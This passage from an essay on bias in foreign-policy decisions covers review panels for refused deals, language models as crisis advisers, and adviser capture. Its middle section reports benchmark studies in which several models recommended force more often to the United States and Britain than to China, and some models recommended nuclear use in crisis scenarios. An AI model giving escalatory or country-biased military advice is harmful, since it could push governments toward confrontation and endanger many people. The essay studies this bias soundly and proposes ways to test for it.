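**Reviews of refused deals.** Governments hold inquiries after attacks and failed wars, so officials learn far more about threats they missed than about agreements they turned down. A standing bipartisan panel could review a sample of both missed threats and refused agreements, perhaps ten years after the decision. Similar feedback made people less cynical in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's trust game. The researchers knew how each stranger would have behaved, but a panel would often have to guess, as historians still do about whether Khrushchev would have accepted arms control in 1961.

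The panel could more reliably judge how the government decided, including whether anyone estimated the rival's response, whether dissenters got a hearing, and whether the president saw the full offer. Tetlock's experiment suggests that officials should know about the review before they decide. The panel would also have to publish cases in which refusal was right, because a public record of only missed opportunities would be one-sided in the opposite direction.

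### Language models as advisers

Governments may also turn to AI for a second opinion. The US Air Force has let its personnel experiment with language models. A model could play devil's advocate at any hour with no career at stake, but its advice may also be biased.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested this with Scale AI, the data company that had urged more military spending on AI. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 scenarios written by specialists, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void, and a model must advise it either to accept its neighbour's position or to send troops into the disputed area. Swapping different countries into each scenario produced 66,473 questions, which the researchers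 put to seven models from 2024.

The models differed most on escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 recommended force most often, and OpenAI's GPT-4o least often. But every model recommended cooperation more than 75% of the time to each of the five main countries, including the United States and China. The models were therefore not uniformly hawkish, and an adviser that readily recommends signing an agreement may also readily recommend force in a crisis.

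The advice also depended on which country was asking. When the choice was between force and no force, three of the seven models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. If the American and Chinese governments consulted the same model in a crisis, its advice might push the Americans harder towards confrontation.

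These results don't show that any model misjudges rivals, because the scenarios have no correct answers and force may sometimes be the right choice. The researchers also tested the models only in English. A government could use their method to look for bias in its own decisions by giving a model a draft AI agreement, then swapping the two countries' names and asking again. If the model's advice changed and the countries' circumstances didn't explain why, the advice would be suspect, much as the Israelis' ratings of a peace plan were when they changed with the name on it.

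Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reported that Qwen2 had chosen the escalatory option almost 45% of the time in this benchmark. It also described a newer study of seven American and Chinese models, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios. DeepSeek and Qwen each chose to threaten nuclear use about 20% of the time.

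CSIS presented escalation mainly as a problem with Chinese models, although it acknowledged that Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory as Qwen2 in the original test. Developers have since released far more capable models, so governments should test the model they plan to use rather than rely on these figures. CSIS wants both countries to test any AI system that will advise on military crises for bias towards escalation and bias for or against particular countries. They could agree on common tests without sharing their models or any secret data, so neither would lose much if the other cheated.

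### Neglect, capture and overcorrection

A law can require a president to receive advice but not to follow it. Congress could make ignoring an official estimate more awkward by requiring a written reply when a president rejects one. That would work better for a president who expects to face voters or a hostile Congress than for one who doesn't care what either thinks.

Leaders can also pressure the people who are supposed to correct them. Pulcini describes how the Nixon administration, which needed evidence of a threat to justify a missile defence, pushed intelligence officials to agree that a new Soviet missile could carry several separately aimed warheads. The officials held to their main conclusion but softened the estimate and added dissenting views from other agencies. These changes reflected the disagreement more accurately, but one White House aide complained that the document now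 avoided any meaningful conclusion.

Hawks gained control of the most important Team B panel through the choice of its members. The Senate committee recommended broadly representative panels and closer supervision, which would make this harder. But someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and a president who wants a certain answer may get to choose that person. An office full of committed doves would also be one-sided.

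Even an honest adviser can do harm by correcting for a bias that analysts don't have. Suppose a president should accept a deal only if the risk of cheating is below 20%, and analysts correctly put the risk at 30%. If an adviser assumes that analysts always exaggerate and halves their estimate to 15%, the president accepts a bad deal. Canadian intelligence forecasts turned out to be underconfident, so governments can't safely assume that every agency errs in the direction its critics expect. A government should therefore score its analysts' forecasts for long enough to learn which way they err before it creates an office to correct them.
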